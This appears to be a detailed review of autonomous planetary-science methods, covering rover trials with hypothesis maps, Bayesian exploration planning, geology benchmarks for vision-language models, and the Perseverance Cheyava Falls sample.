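In the rover-directed scenario, scientists supplied the hypothesis map, the mineral table, the start and end points, and a list of measurements to make at each stop. After each stop, the software updated the map, found the most uncertain place within 50 metres and planned a route to it. The contact instruments always measured a spot 20 centimetres in front of the rover, so that people could not influence the results by choosing promising rocks.

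In Arizona, the rover sent its data to the scientists after every stop. Waiting for their replies slowed it so much that the trial did not fully test its autonomy. In Utah, it reported at the end of the day, and the scientists could correct the map before the next day. They also still had some influence over its route, because they could suggest stops and the rover gave priority to any within 50 metres.

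The third scenario added astronauts, played by planetary scientists with geological expertise. In Arizona, one astronaut walked to the same stops as the rover and could send it somewhere else. In Utah, two astronauts followed their own route while the rover chose its stops from the hypothesis map, and they planned to meet it at a few places.

### Hourly rates in Utah

The table gives the rover's results at Yellow Cat Flat. In a separate run, the team let the rover search for uncertain places within 100 metres instead of 50.

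| Measure | Human-directed | Rover-directed, 50 m | Rover-directed, 100 m | Rover with astronauts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of trial | 20.9 hours | 9.0 hours | 3.4 hours | 12.5 hours |
| Stops per hour | 0.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| Mast spectra per hour | 12.4 | 42.9 | 92.7 | 18.5 |
| Rover images per hour | 11.5 | 42.0 | 63.2 | 9.8 |
| Contact infrared spectra per hour | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
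| Distance per hour | 0.40 km | 0.59 km | 0.87 km | 0.24 km |

With the 50-metre limit, the rover made about nine times as many stops per hour as it did under human direction, and took more than three times as many mast spectra. This was mainly because it did not have to wait for people to study the data. The 100-metre run was faster still, probably both because the search was wider and because the team left out most of the contact measurements.

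The scientists also made fewer stops than the rover and studied each one more closely. The hourly rates imply about 10 stops in the whole human-directed trial and 41 in the rover-directed 50-metre trial, although Noe Dobrea and colleagues say that they kept the number of stops the same. The rates imply roughly 56 contact infrared spectra under human direction and 41 under rover direction, an average of five or six per stop for the scientists and one for the rover.

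The time saved could be greater on Mars, where scientists may need a whole command cycle to respond to new data. But human direction in the trial meant controlling the rover step by step, without programs such as AEGIS that already collect some data on Mars while people are out of contact. The advantage would also shrink if the rover had to drill or collect samples, which Noe Dobrea and colleagues expect would slow it significantly.

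### How the conclusions compared with the known geology

The rocks at Yellow Cat Flat formed from river and lake sediment. Metamorphism later altered some of them slightly, and soil formed on others. The table compares this history with the conclusions from each stage of the trials.

| Stage | Conclusion about the rocks |
|---|---|
| Starting map from aerial data | Mainly hydrothermal or slightly metamorphic |
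| Human-directed | Sediment, followed by hydrothermal alteration and slight metamorphism |
| Rover-directed | Sediment from rivers, lakes or seas |
| Astronauts with rover | No change to the conclusion about origin |
| Geologist's survey | Sediment from rivers and lakes, with some slight metamorphism and soil formation |

The starting map did not place river, lake or sea sediment among the leading origins for any unit. Measurements on the ground made such sediment a leading origin in all eight units listed for the rover-directed trial, although hydrothermal and igneous origins remained almost as likely in one of them. The rover therefore did more than confirm the information scientists had loaded onto it.

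The rover's conclusion was more specific than the scientists' about how the sediment was deposited. The scientists called the rocks sedimentary but did not say whether rivers, lakes or something else had deposited the material. However, the rover's software had only six categories, and none covered sediment deposited by wind, so it could not have identified a wind-blown origin even if the evidence had supported one.

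The scientists gave a better account than the map of what happened to the rocks after they formed. The map treats the possible origins as mutually exclusive, with probabilities that must add up to 1, but a rock can form in a lake and later be altered by hot water. In many units, hydrothermal activity and soil formation each kept a probability of 10% to 20%. Noe Dobrea and colleagues found that mixed probabilities tended to occur where later processes had altered the sediment. A geologist could recognise the mixture as a sequence of events, but the map cannot distinguish two successive events from uncertainty about which one happened.

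### Whether more data meant more science

Noe Dobrea and colleagues report that rover-directed exploration gave a greater science yield, which they measured by the rate of data collection. This rate does not measure how useful the data are for testing hypotheses, since a hundred spectra of the same clay would raise it more than one spectrum that rules out a hypothesis.

The extra data from the rover-directed and astronaut trials did not change the conclusions about origin, because the probabilities had settled after 10 to 20 measurements. The researchers argue that more observations still increase the chance of an unexpected discovery, which is plausible because a rover that visits 41 places is more likely to pass something unusual than one that visits 10. But the trials did not measure discoveries, so how much the chance improved is unknown.

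Probabilities that have stopped changing are also weaker evidence than they may seem, because repeated readings of one clay layer are not independent tests of how the layer formed. If the software counts each reading as independent evidence, it can assign a very high probability to an answer that depends on a single entry in its table.

The order of the trials makes the comparison less certain, because one science team worked through all three scenarios. The researchers ran the human-directed trial first and fixed the starting hypothesis map before it began, so that its results could not affect the map. But partway through the rover-directed trial at Yellow Cat Flat, the scientists, who had already studied the site, reviewed the map and sent the rover a new one with more suggested stops. Separate teams that had not seen each other's results would have given a fairer test.

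People also handled the contact instruments. The rover's software interpreted the readings, but the trials did not test whether a robotic arm could place the instruments safely and accurately on rough ground at the same pace. The evidence for autonomy is strongest in driving, taking spectra from the mast and choosing the next stop.

### Astronauts alongside the rover

The two astronauts in Utah were Maria Banks and Ernie Bell, according to TREX. They worked for 18.1 hours, averaging 2.8 stops and nearly two samples per hour. They could climb slopes that Zoë could not, dig trenches, and follow a layer of rock across the site to see how it related to the other layers.

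Noe Dobrea and colleagues report that the astronauts, unlike the rover, could also weigh the value of visiting another area against the time it would take. The rover's software only searched for the greatest uncertainty.

Zoë broke down for long periods during this trial and missed some of its meetings with the astronauts. A member of the field team stood in for it, so the trial only partly tested how people and a self-directed rover would work together. The reported hourly rates exclude the rover's downtime. The astronauts also belonged to the science team and had taken part in the earlier trials, so some of their success may have come from knowing the site.

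The researchers propose using the methods in sequence. Scientists would first build a hypothesis map from orbital data, and a rover would then test it and identify the remaining questions. Astronauts would visit only the places where answering those questions required their skills, which would reduce their time in danger outside.

### The kaolinite error

The error in the worked example resembles one that occurred in Arizona. The mineral table gave hydrothermal activity as an origin of kaolinite but left out soil formation. The rover kept finding kaolinite, so the software kept favouring a hydrothermal origin. More measurements could not correct this, because the software interpreted every new kaolinite reading using the same faulty entry.

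Zoë was supposed to contact the scientists if it found a mineral that was not connected to any of its hypotheses. This error did not trigger a message because the table listed a possible origin for kaolinite.

Limited computing power contributed to gaps in the table. In the first season, processing time rose with the square of the number of minerals, so the researchers included only some of them, which proved too few. For Utah, they grouped minerals that form in similar ways and linked each group to its possible origins, which let them include many more minerals without slowing the software too much.

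A larger table can still contain mistakes, so Noe Dobrea and colleagues also recommend that scientists check and correct the map between command cycles. They conclude that one more exchange with the scientists in Arizona would have revealed the error and let the rover produce better results in the next cycle. The rover can collect data for a day without help, but a person has to notice when its results make no geological sense and question its assumptions before they affect too many decisions.

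### Planning several measurements ahead

Zoë's software looked for the most uncertain place nearby. But visiting a place does little to reduce the uncertainty if the rover's instruments cannot distinguish between the place's possible origins. *An Approach to Autonomous Science by Modeling Geological Knowledge in a Bayesian Framework* (Arora, Fitch and Sukkarieh, 2017) presents a method that estimates how much a measurement is likely to reduce the uncertainty. The method also plans several moves ahead and chooses which sensor to use.

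Their software represents scientific knowledge as a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with probabilities for how they affect one another. The type of place, such as a riverbed, desert or volcanic area, affects which rocks are present and how much of a certain mineral the ground contains. A camera can measure the rocks' size, shape and colour, which depend on the type of rock, and a second sensor detects the mineral with ultraviolet light. The software can then use these observations to update the probabilities for the type of place, which no sensor can measure directly.

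The expected gain from a measurement is the present entropy minus the average entropy afterwards:

Expected gain = H(now) − [P(z₁) H(after z₁) + P(z₂) H(after z₂) + …]

Here, z₁, z₂ and so on are the possible results. In the kaolinite example with the complete table, the rover has a 41% chance of finding the mineral, which would reduce the entropy from 1.49 bits to 1.07. It has a 59% chance of not finding it, which would raise the entropy slightly, to 1.51 bits, because the leading origin would become less likely. The expected gain is about 0.16 bits. The rover can compare this with the gain from other measurements and with the time or energy they take.

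There are far too many possible sequences of moves and results to calculate them all, so the software uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Each branch of the tree is a sequence of moves and measurements. The search repeats four steps:

1. **Select.** Follow the most promising branch so far, while giving some preference to branches the search has rarely tried.
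2. **Expand.** Add one new move to the end of that branch.
3. **Simulate.** Continue with random moves until the budget of time or energy runs out. Draw likely results from the current probabilities, and add up the reduction in entropy.
4. **Update.** Record the total for every move on the branch.

After 50 or 100 rounds, the rover makes the first move with the best average, takes a real measurement and plans again.

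In simulations on 50 random maps, the camera used one unit of the budget and the ultraviolet sensor used eight. With a budget of 100 units, tree search gained an average of 257 bits of information, compared with 232 for a "greedy" method that always chose the action with the highest immediate gain per unit. A fixed pattern gained 157 bits and random moves gained 131. With a budget of 50 units, the greedy method beat tree search when the search was limited to 50 rounds, so planning ahead is not always worth the computing time.

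The gain was much smaller with a real rover. In *Multi-Modal Active Perception for Information Gathering in Science Missions*, Arora, Furlong and colleagues (2017) tested their method on Continuum, a research rover, in an indoor Mars yard at a museum in Sydney. The greedy method often became trapped among the rocks, so they compared tree search with random moves, in ten trials each. They report that the software gave the correct type of place an average probability of 0.41 with tree search and 0.39 with random moves. Guessing would have given 0.33. They describe the improvement over random moves as almost 25%, but the two averages differ by only about 5%. The yard was small, and some of its rocks were not in the network.

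### Learning a relationship during the mission

A Bayesian network can contain mistakes like the one in Zoë's table, so Arora and colleagues also let a simulated rover revise some of its prior knowledge. They based the problem on a 2014 NASA expedition in the Mojave Desert, where a rover searched for underground water with a neutron spectrometer. Scientists discovered only after the expedition that the brightness of the ground was related to the spectrometer's readings. If they had known earlier, they could have used quick camera images to decide where to make the slower neutron measurements.

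The software keeps a count for each combination of terrain and water level. The estimated probability of water level w on terrain t is

P(w | t) = αwt / (α1t + α2t + …)

Each α is a count. If every count starts at 1, the three water levels are equally likely on pale ground. If the rover then finds little water at eight pale sites, the counts become 9, 1 and 1, and the probability of little water rises to 9/11, or 82%. When a result is uncertain, the software splits the added count among the possible combinations. Every level starts with a probability above zero, so later evidence can still increase it.

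This method would not have corrected the kaolinite error without additional evidence. In the desert problem, the neutron spectrometer gives separate evidence of water, which the software can compare with the terrain. Zoë had no instrument that could indicate a rock's origin independently of its minerals. To learn that kaolinite also forms in soil, it would have needed other evidence that a unit was soil, such as its texture or the shape of its layers.

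Learning also did not guarantee better exploration. When the simulated rover began with no knowledge of the area, tree search usually did about as well as driving back and forth in a regular pattern. It did clearly better when the rover started with partial information about the terrain or how the terrain relates to water. The researchers also rearranged 100 pairs of images and neutron readings from the expedition into random maps. On these maps, tree search reduced the rover's uncertainty more than the regular pattern did, but its estimates of the water were no more accurate.

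### Legged robots that suggest sites

In another project, software suggests where to measure next and why, and a scientist decides. Wilson, Nachon and colleagues (2026), in *Legged Autonomous Surface Science In Analogue Environments (LASSIE)*, tested the method with a four-legged robot and a separate robotic leg. Both measure the strength of the ground by how hard it pushes back against a foot. Every step the robot takes therefore produces scientific data, and the main problem is deciding where stepping would be most useful.

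The scientist first chooses a line across the site, states a hypothesis and picks some places to measure. The software then scores other places for exploration, which fills gaps between existing measurements, and for verification, which tests places where the results disagree with the hypothesis. The scores are based on studies of how expert scientists choose sites. In those studies, experts tended to explore first and test their hypothesis later, and the software predicted more than 90% of the places they chose.

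At White Sands in New Mexico, the hypothesis was that the ground became stronger from the sheltered side of one dune to the start of the next. Loose sand on the first dune resisted the robotic leg with less than 5 newtons, about the weight of half a kilogram. Farther along, a hard crust resisted with about 30 newtons at a depth of only one centimetre. Such crusts help hold dunes in place, and a camera may not show how strong they are.

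Three geoscientists considered nine rounds of suggestions and accepted a suggestion in six rounds. They never accepted the place that scored highest for filling a gap or for testing the hypothesis. They chose places that did some of both, and they changed the balance as more data arrived. Wilson and colleagues conclude that software with fixed weights cannot represent how experts make these choices.

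The software's explanations helped the team find a mismatch on Mount Hood in Oregon, where patches of ice had sharp edges. The software treated measurements as about equally valuable all along the line, as on the smooth ground where its model came from. The geoscientist wanted most of them near the edges of the ice, where the ground changed abruptly. After comparing the software's explanations with the geoscientist's reasons, the team had the robot take closely spaced measurements across the edges. In future, the robot could walk slowly and measure carefully near an edge, then trot across uniform ground.

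A scientist can also accept a suggested place but disagree with the reason, or agree with the reason but know a better place. In either case, the researchers learn which part of the software's model to change. Someone checking the kaolinite result this way might have asked why the software had considered only a hydrothermal origin.

These trials were small, with three geoscientists at White Sands and one trying the explanations on Mount Hood. They measured whether people accepted the suggestions, not whether people learned more from the suggested places than they would have from their own choices. Wilson and colleagues expect that robots will need less supervision as scientists correct the software, but at present a person approves every new place. This would work well for an astronaut with a robot nearby. If scientists on Earth had to approve every measurement on Mars, each suggestion could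 delay the rover by a command cycle. The hypothesis map avoids this delay by letting the rover continue alone until the end of the day.

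## Interpreting landscapes and rocks with AI models

A hypothesis map can only be used to choose between explanations that people have listed. Vision-language models can write their own explanations, and several research teams have tested how well these fit the evidence. SelenoVLM, a small model built to interpret the Moon, can describe lava plains and the order of their layers but cannot work out their ages from images. Larger general models describe satellite images of Earth well but are much worse at identifying the rocks in them. When AI agents plan experiments to test a geological hypothesis, they include most of the experiments that scientists used, along with many that scientists did not use.

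### Events that nobody can repeat

A geologist cannot rerun a flood the way a chemist can repeat an experiment to check a result, and has to reconstruct it from what it left behind, such as a bed of gravel. In 1995, the philosopher Robert Frodeman described geology as an interpretive and historical science. *Verifiably Grounded Machine Interpretation of Lunar Geology* (Sander, Wohlfarth and Wöhler, 2026) took this view as the starting point for SelenoVLM.

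Geological traces often fit more than one history. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MineralExp*, point out that different processes can produce similar minerals and chemistry, and that later events often alter the record of earlier ones. Geologists therefore keep several explanations open and look for observations that would distinguish between them. Thomas Chamberlin, a nineteenth-century American geologist, called this the method of multiple working hypotheses and intended it to stop scientists from growing too fond of one theory.

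Interpretation is harder to test than recognition. For a picture of a bright crater on one of the Moon's dark plains, the correct label is "crater". A description would add that the crater's debris lies on top of the dark rock, and an explanation would be that lava flooded the area before an impact dug the crater. A model can get the label right but miss the debris, or write a plausible history of lava and impacts without using anything in the picture.

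*LithoBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested these skills separately with 10,000 questions about satellite images, mostly of bare rock and loose ground in north-western China. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models had particular trouble explaining how rocks formed and reasoning in several steps. Small models trained on the benchmark's own examples beat the large ones on multiple-choice questions, but the extra training helped most with identifying and comparing rocks.

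### How SelenoVLM learned to read a site

SelenoVLM, released in August 2026, writes a paragraph of geological interpretation for a piece of the Moon about 51 by 67 kilometres. It receives four maps of the site:

- a grey photographic mosaic
- a map of surface height
- a colour map that compares brightness at different wavelengths, which depends partly on the minerals present
- a geological map that divides the surface into 49 kinds of unit

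Sander and colleagues first trained a network to fill in hidden parts of these maps from the visible parts. They then connected the network to Qwen2.5, a general language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The main difficulty was that most lunar lava plains look alike, so a language model can learn to write one convincing paragraph about a typical plain and use it everywhere. The researchers therefore designed the training text so that the model could not reproduce it without reading the maps. Each example opens with the site's average brightness, range of heights, roughness and a colour ratio. For lava plains, a sentence about age follows. The rest is a paragraph that another AI model wrote from captions and scientific literature.

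The precision of the measurements affected how many of the training texts were distinct from one another. With only verbal descriptions such as "very dark", 35% of the texts for lava plains were distinct. Rounded numbers raised this to 44%, but coarser rounding of the heights and roughness lowered it to 13%.

The researchers also withheld the site's coordinates. When an early version of the model received them, it learned which geology belonged to which location and made almost no use of the maps.

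### Swapping the maps

To find out whether SelenoVLM's text depends on the site, Sander and colleagues fed it a reference description one word at a time and recorded its most likely next word at each point. They then repeated the process with the maps of a different site. The swap rate is

swap rate = predictions that change / all predictions

They calculated a removal rate the same way, but with the map information blanked out. Suppose that, for a 100-word text, removing the maps changes 60 predictions but swapping them changes only two. The model has then learned to detect that a map is present, but not which map it is. Earlier versions of SelenoVLM behaved much like this.

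In a test on 500 sites from regions left out of the training, swapping the maps changed 52% of the final version's predictions, and removing the maps changed 63%. The text therefore depended on the particular site, but this test does not show whether it was correct.

The researchers compared the stated measurements with the maps, and about 46% were correct within a small tolerance. The next table gives results for 120 of the sites, where the researchers also tested general models. "Highlands" are the Moon's older, paler regions, where an age for lava plains does not apply.

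| Measure | SelenoVLM | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated measurements that were correct | 49% | 30% | 22% |
| Sites where it named the main geological unit | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| Lava plains for which it gave an age | 73% | 80% | 98% |
| Highland sites for which it wrongly gave a lava age | 2% | 11% | 68% |

SelenoVLM had a considerable advantage, because it was trained on exactly these measurements, while the other models received the maps as ordinary pictures. GPT-5.6 Terra also ran with little reasoning and Claude Opus 5 with none. A few lines of code could calculate a site's average brightness exactly, so the first row is useful only as a check that the model reads its maps. The second row is less impressive than it looks, because geologists had already decided where each unit lay, and the model had to read their decision from the geological map it was given.

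SelenoVLM came closer to interpretation in a conversation about a site in Mare Serenitatis. Its replies included the argument that a bright crater must be younger than the lava because the crater cuts through it, and they listed the units from oldest to youngest. They also placed some of the lava in Oceanus Procellarum, a different plain. The researchers had picked each reply from 10 to 12 attempts, so the conversation shows what the model can produce in a good attempt.

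### Ages that follow the average

Scientists date lunar lava plains by counting craters, because an older surface has had more time to collect them. They convert these counts to ages in years using laboratory-dated rocks from the Apollo and Luna missions.

When SelenoVLM had only the maps, its ages were wrong by 0.425 billion years on average. Giving every site the same typical age would have produced an average error of 0.430 billion years, and the difference between the two errors is well within the statistical uncertainty. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra were no more accurate than a constant age either.

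SelenoVLM misdated the unusually young lava of eastern Oceanus Procellarum by more than 0.8 billion years. The researchers trained one version of the model with the region's published ages and another without them, and both gave ages of about 3.45 billion years, close to the average for lunar lava plains. Adding crater counts to the training text made the ages less accurate across the plains as a whole.

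The maps contained some information about age. A simple statistical model predicted ages from the numbers that SelenoVLM's image network passes to its language model, and it did slightly better than a constant guess. The language model therefore received a weak signal that it did not use. Sander and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged this, because a model that always gives a typical age is rarely far wrong, but they did not test the idea. Even predictions from the true crater counts had an average error of 0.361 billion years, because a site of this size has too few craters for a precise date.

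The researchers then let a search program add published information to the model's instructions, including the age of the nearest dated lava unit within about 240 kilometres. At 92% of the sites where SelenoVLM received such a record and stated an age, its age was now within 50 million years of the supplied one. When the researchers secretly raised or lowered the supplied age by 500 million years, SelenoVLM's stated age shifted by about 70% of that amount.

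Using only the maps, SelenoVLM estimated that one site in Oceanus Procellarum was 3.1 billion years old and identified the wrong plain. When it was also given the published record, it corrected the age to 2.1 billion years and identified the right plain.

But the dated unit nearest to a site does not always contain it. In a stricter test on 93 sites, the search supplied the right age for 73, and SelenoVLM's average error on those was 0.087 billion years. It also copied the wrong ages supplied for the other 20, where its average error was 1.38 billion years. Across all the sites for which it stated an age, it did no better than giving every site the same age. A search that checked the boundaries of each unit would remove many of these errors.

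Human geologists also look up published ages instead of dating a lava plain from one small area. But a published age is only as reliable as its source, and looking one up is impossible for most rocks that a rover encounters on Mars, because nobody has dated them.

SelenoVLM was tested on a favourable case, because scientists understand the Moon's volcanic plains unusually well and the model applies their existing account to new sites instead of proposing a new one. It works from orbital maps and has had no training on rocks seen from the surface. Its language model is also small by current standards. Geologists have not yet assessed its explanations systematically, so the evidence for its map reading is stronger than the evidence for the quality of its geology.

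Even so, the tests were more demanding than those for an earlier lunar model. Inal and colleagues (2026) tested that model in *LLaVA-LE* with 190 questions that a language model wrote from captions of 50 lunar images. Sander and colleagues object that the AI judges compared the answers with text based on the captions and never saw the images. A fluent answer could therefore score well without depending on the image.

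### Labelling and finding landforms on Mars

The main benchmarks for Mars test how well models recognise features in images. *Mars-Bench* (Purohit, Gajera and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of labelled images from two orbiters and three rovers. Its tasks include finding craters, volcanic cones, landslides, frost and dust devils.

The researchers tested two general vision-language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o Mini, on 500 images from each of six sets. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that it finds):

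F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Gemini scored 0.84 and GPT 0.70 at listing what was visible in Curiosity's pictures, such as sand, rock and sky, which also appear in everyday photographs. Their scores fell to 0.32 and 0.30 for types of Martian landform seen from orbit, and to 0.41 and 0.51 for types of crater. Both models date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The gap between everyday objects and specialist categories has persisted in later tests.

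*MarsRetrieval* (Wang, Wang and Wei, 2026) tested models that search for images. Such a model turns a phrase and an image into two lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. In one task, each model ranked 1,185 images for each of 48 landforms. The score, called average precision, is high when the correct images come near the top. If a landform has two correct images and the model ranks them first and fourth, its score is the average of 1/1 and 2/4, or 75%.

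The best general model, PE-Core, scored 20.9%, and MarScope, which had extra training on Mars images, scored 71.9%. The comparison might have favoured MarScope, because the researchers had used it to find candidate images for 38 of the landforms. But MarScope did about as well on the other ten and kept a large lead.

A search of 1.4 million image tiles covering the planet suggests why the general models did badly. When the researchers searched for yardangs, ridges carved by wind, PE-Core scored 2.6 out of 100 with a written query and 34.2 with example pictures. It could often match one yardang to another but was barely able to link the word to the landform. General models have less trouble with ordinary descriptions. In an image-caption matching task, the best of them ranked the right image first 45% of the time, compared with 35% for MarScope.

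MarsRetrieval did not include conversational models such as Claude or GPT. Its landforms are grouped by origin, such as wind or volcanic activity, but a model can match an image to a name without evaluating any evidence for that origin. In *MarsRecon*, Juston, Naik and Mahajan (2026) describe another Mars model, which is at an earlier stage. They trained it on unlabelled orbital images and say it still needs geological tests.

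### Newer models on the geology of Earth

Researchers have tested stronger models on harder questions about Earth. *Benchmarking Reasoning Reliability, Prior-Evidence Contrast, and Spectral Discrimination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) introduced HyGeoBench, a set of 10,000 questions. Most of them concern satellite images, some taken in infrared light. The researchers checked the answers against geological maps. The table shows scores out of 100 on the open-ended questions, where the models could not choose from a list.

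| Task | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the colour, texture and shape of an area | 74 | 69 | 69 |
| Describe how areas lie in relation to each other | 81 | 79 | 75 |
| Identify the geological unit | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| List the main rock types in a unit | 13 | 16 | 10 |
| Tell similar units apart | 16 | 24 | 11 |

The models described the images well but mostly failed to identify the rocks. Part of the difficulty may be that different rocks can look the same from space and that the maps use over a thousand categories. The main comparison includes no human geologists, so it does not show how much better an expert would do.

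Multiple-choice scores were higher, but they can be misleading. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 52 on the multiple-choice questions without seeing any images and 45 with them. It must have got many answers from the wording of the options and general knowledge.

A model can also give the right answer with bad reasoning. Qwen3.8 Max correctly chose granite as the main rock in one image, but its explanation misidentified a river and wrongly treated dark areas as evidence of granite.

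HyGeoBench also directly tests whether a model's general knowledge overrides the evidence in an image. It pairs a general question with a question about a specific image, and the two have different right answers. In an invented example, the first might ask whether granite usually forms high or low ground, and the second might show a place where it forms low ground. When they answered the general question correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 gave the same, wrong answer for the image about 70% of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so 75% of the time.

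The ages SelenoVLM gave had the same fault, which occurred here in much larger models given images of a different planet. Tools helped a little: when Claude Opus 5.5 could enlarge parts of an image, search geological literature and compare labelled examples, it repeated the general answer 68% of the time, and its overall score rose from 48 to 51.

### Choosing experiments to test a hypothesis

MineralExp, also from November 2026, comes closest to the decisions a science team makes. In each of its 277 cases, an AI agent receives a hypothesis about how an ore deposit formed, a summary of the local geology, and a list of the available samples. The agent must choose which experiments would test the hypothesis.

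Suppose the hypothesis is that a body of molten rock supplied the metal in a deposit. The rock and the deposit would need to have compatible ages, and the metal would need to have come from the same source as the rock. One experiment could date both, and another could compare their isotopes (forms of an element that differ in mass). The agent also has to state which results would support or weaken the hypothesis, and what each experiment could not establish.

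The researchers took the cases from published studies and removed the findings. They sorted the possible experiments into 19 types, such as finding the source of the metals or dating the deposit. The right answer for each case was the set of types the original scientists had used, which contained 3.5 types on average.

For example, if the scientists used four types and the agent chose eight, including all four, its recall would be 100%, its precision 50% and its F1 67%. Choosing all 19 would keep recall at 100% but reduce F1 to 35%.

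The researchers tested seven models, each in four software frameworks that let a model use tools and work in steps. The table shows results for four of the models in OpenCode, the framework that produced the best score. The precision figures can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 71% | 58% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78% | 49% | 60% |
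| Qwen3.8-27B | 77% | 44% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 86% | 32% | 47% |

DeepSeek found most of the right experiments by choosing nearly ten types per case, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose four or five. Frameworks designed for biology and chemistry used far more computing than OpenCode but did not improve the best score.

Some experiments are common in every kind of study, so choosing the six most common types for every case, without reading the hypothesis, would give an F1 of about 47%. Identifying those six requires seeing the answers first, but the score is a useful baseline. DeepSeek did no better than it, and GPT-6.1 Sol beat it by 17 points. The best agents were therefore using the details of the case, though less selectively than the scientists did.

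Choosing the right type of experiment is also easier than designing one. An AI judge compared the agents' plans with the 1,572 experiments in the original studies. GPT-6.1 Sol's plans at least partly covered 84% to 86% of them, depending on the framework, but fully covered only 23% to 27%. According to MineralExp, agents reliably proposed standard techniques but had trouble specifying which generation of a mineral to analyse, at what scale, and what to compare it with, details that often determine whether a result can distinguish between two explanations.

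Some of the extra experiments were defensible, because the reference is what one group of scientists did and published, and another group might have had good reasons to do more. An unnecessary test costs money in a laboratory with plenty of rock, but on Mars it might take a command cycle or use up a sample. An agent that proposed twice as many measurements as it needed would therefore be a poor guide for a rover.

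MineralExp did not test the strongest models available, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of reasoning about scientific images from many fields, gives some idea of the difference. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, compared with 60% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 59% for GPT-6.1 Sol. A newer model might do better on MineralExp, but a lead of a few points on general scientific images is not enough to predict how much better.

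### What the benchmarks do not yet measure

Each of these benchmarks covers part of a field geologist's work. Mars-Bench includes rover images but requires only labels. SelenoVLM writes explanations, but from orbital maps. *Geo-Expert* (2026) tests text-only deduction with questions from geology textbooks. In MineralExp, the agent chooses experiments, but people have already written the hypothesis and summarised the field observations, and the agent never receives a result.

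No benchmark yet gives a current model a rover's images and spectra and follows it through an investigation. Such a test would require the model to suggest competing explanations, choose a measurement with limited resources, and decide whether to revise its explanations in light of the result. The model would also have to handle failed measurements, such as a laser shot that hit the soil beside the rock. A harder version would require the model to find the question to investigate. At Marias Pass, Curiosity's scientists had no hypothesis about silica until they noticed unexpected readings.

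Such a test would be hard to mark. AI models have made fast progress in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but nobody can check a history of Mars in the same way. Scientists still do not know, for example, whether life helped form the features of the Cheyava Falls rock. If a benchmark were built on published interpretations, a model would lose marks for disagreeing with them, even if it was right. Sites on Earth are more suitable because geologists can return to dig, drill and date the rocks after the model has given its answer.

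The choice of sites in a benchmark would matter as much as how the answers are marked. A model that relies on what is usually true will do well at typical sites and badly at unusual ones, as SelenoVLM did on the young lava of eastern Oceanus Procellarum. Unusual sites are often the ones a science team most wants to study, and a model could miss the important rocks there and still earn a high average score if the benchmark contained few such sites.

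## Choosing samples and judging possible signs of life

On 21 July 2024, Perseverance drilled a core from Cheyava Falls, a reddish rock about a metre long in an ancient river valley at the edge of Jezero crater. The core, named Sapphire Canyon, is the mission's best candidate for evidence of past life on Mars. Software steered the rover part of the way there and timed its activities, but people noticed the rock, chose the measurements, decided to drill and worked out what the results might mean.

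A year later, the mission's scientists published their analysis in *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars* (Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues, 2025). They conclude that the rock contains potential biosignatures, and that studying the core on Earth offers the best chance of finding out how these formed.

### The route to Bright Angel

Cheyava Falls lies in Bright Angel, an area of pale rock on the northern side of the valley Neretva Vallis. The pale colour stood out in pictures from orbit. Moreland (2024), in *A Bright New Abrasion*, lists the colour, surface texture and position beside an old river as reasons for the visit. The scientists also hoped to find rocks unlike those of the neighbouring Margin Unit.

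In early 2024, as the rover drove along a ridge beside the valley, boulders became so common that AutoNav usually stopped. Average drives fell from more than 100 metres a sol to a few tens. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Fords an Ancient River to Reach Science Target* (2024) reports that route planners had been looking for a safe way down and a gap in the valley's dunes wide enough for the rover. When pictures showed both, they sent the rover into the valley, cutting several weeks from the expected journey.

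AutoNav helped steer the rover across the valley floor, AEGIS picked some of the laser targets along the way, and the rover arrived on 9 June. AutoNav could detect that the paths ahead were unsafe, but people had to choose a different route.

### From the first survey to the core

The rover began its detailed work about 110 metres from Cheyava Falls, at a patch of ground-down rock called Walhalla Glades. SHERLOC found organic matter there, carbon-based material that living things contain but that also forms without life. PIXL found tiny dark specks rich in iron and phosphorus.

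According to Scientific American's *This Is the Most Exciting Rock Ever Found on Mars*, the scientists noticed Cheyava Falls in late June and worked around the clock to get data and a core before the rover had to leave for other targets. The rock had pale spots with dark rims, which nobody had seen on Mars before. Team member Morgan Cable recalls the first reaction as "Whoa, what is that?" in JPL's *Meet the Mars Samples* (2025).

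| Step | What software did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to Bright Angel, up to 9 June | Steered between waypoints and stopped at hazards | To visit the pale rocks and cross the valley floor |
| Walhalla Glades, sol 1180 | Timed the activities | Where to grind and what to measure |
| First close-up of Cheyava Falls, sol 1188 | Timed the activities | That the rock deserved a long stop |
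| Chemical scans, up to sol 1213 | Timed the scans; programs on Earth converted X-ray counts into amounts of each element | Which areas to scan and which readings to group together |
| Core, sol 1215 | Ran the drilling and sealing | To use a tube on this rock, and where to drill |
| Rocks across the valley, sols 1228 to 1242 | Timed the activities | Which rocks to compare with Cheyava Falls |

SHERLOC's focusing motor had failed six months earlier, so the rover's arm had to hold the instrument at the right distance. The instrument was between 1.1 and 1.8 millimetres out of focus at the three places where it found organic matter. An error of 1.5 millimetres reduces the signal by about 35%, so the scientists had to allow for focus when they compared rocks.

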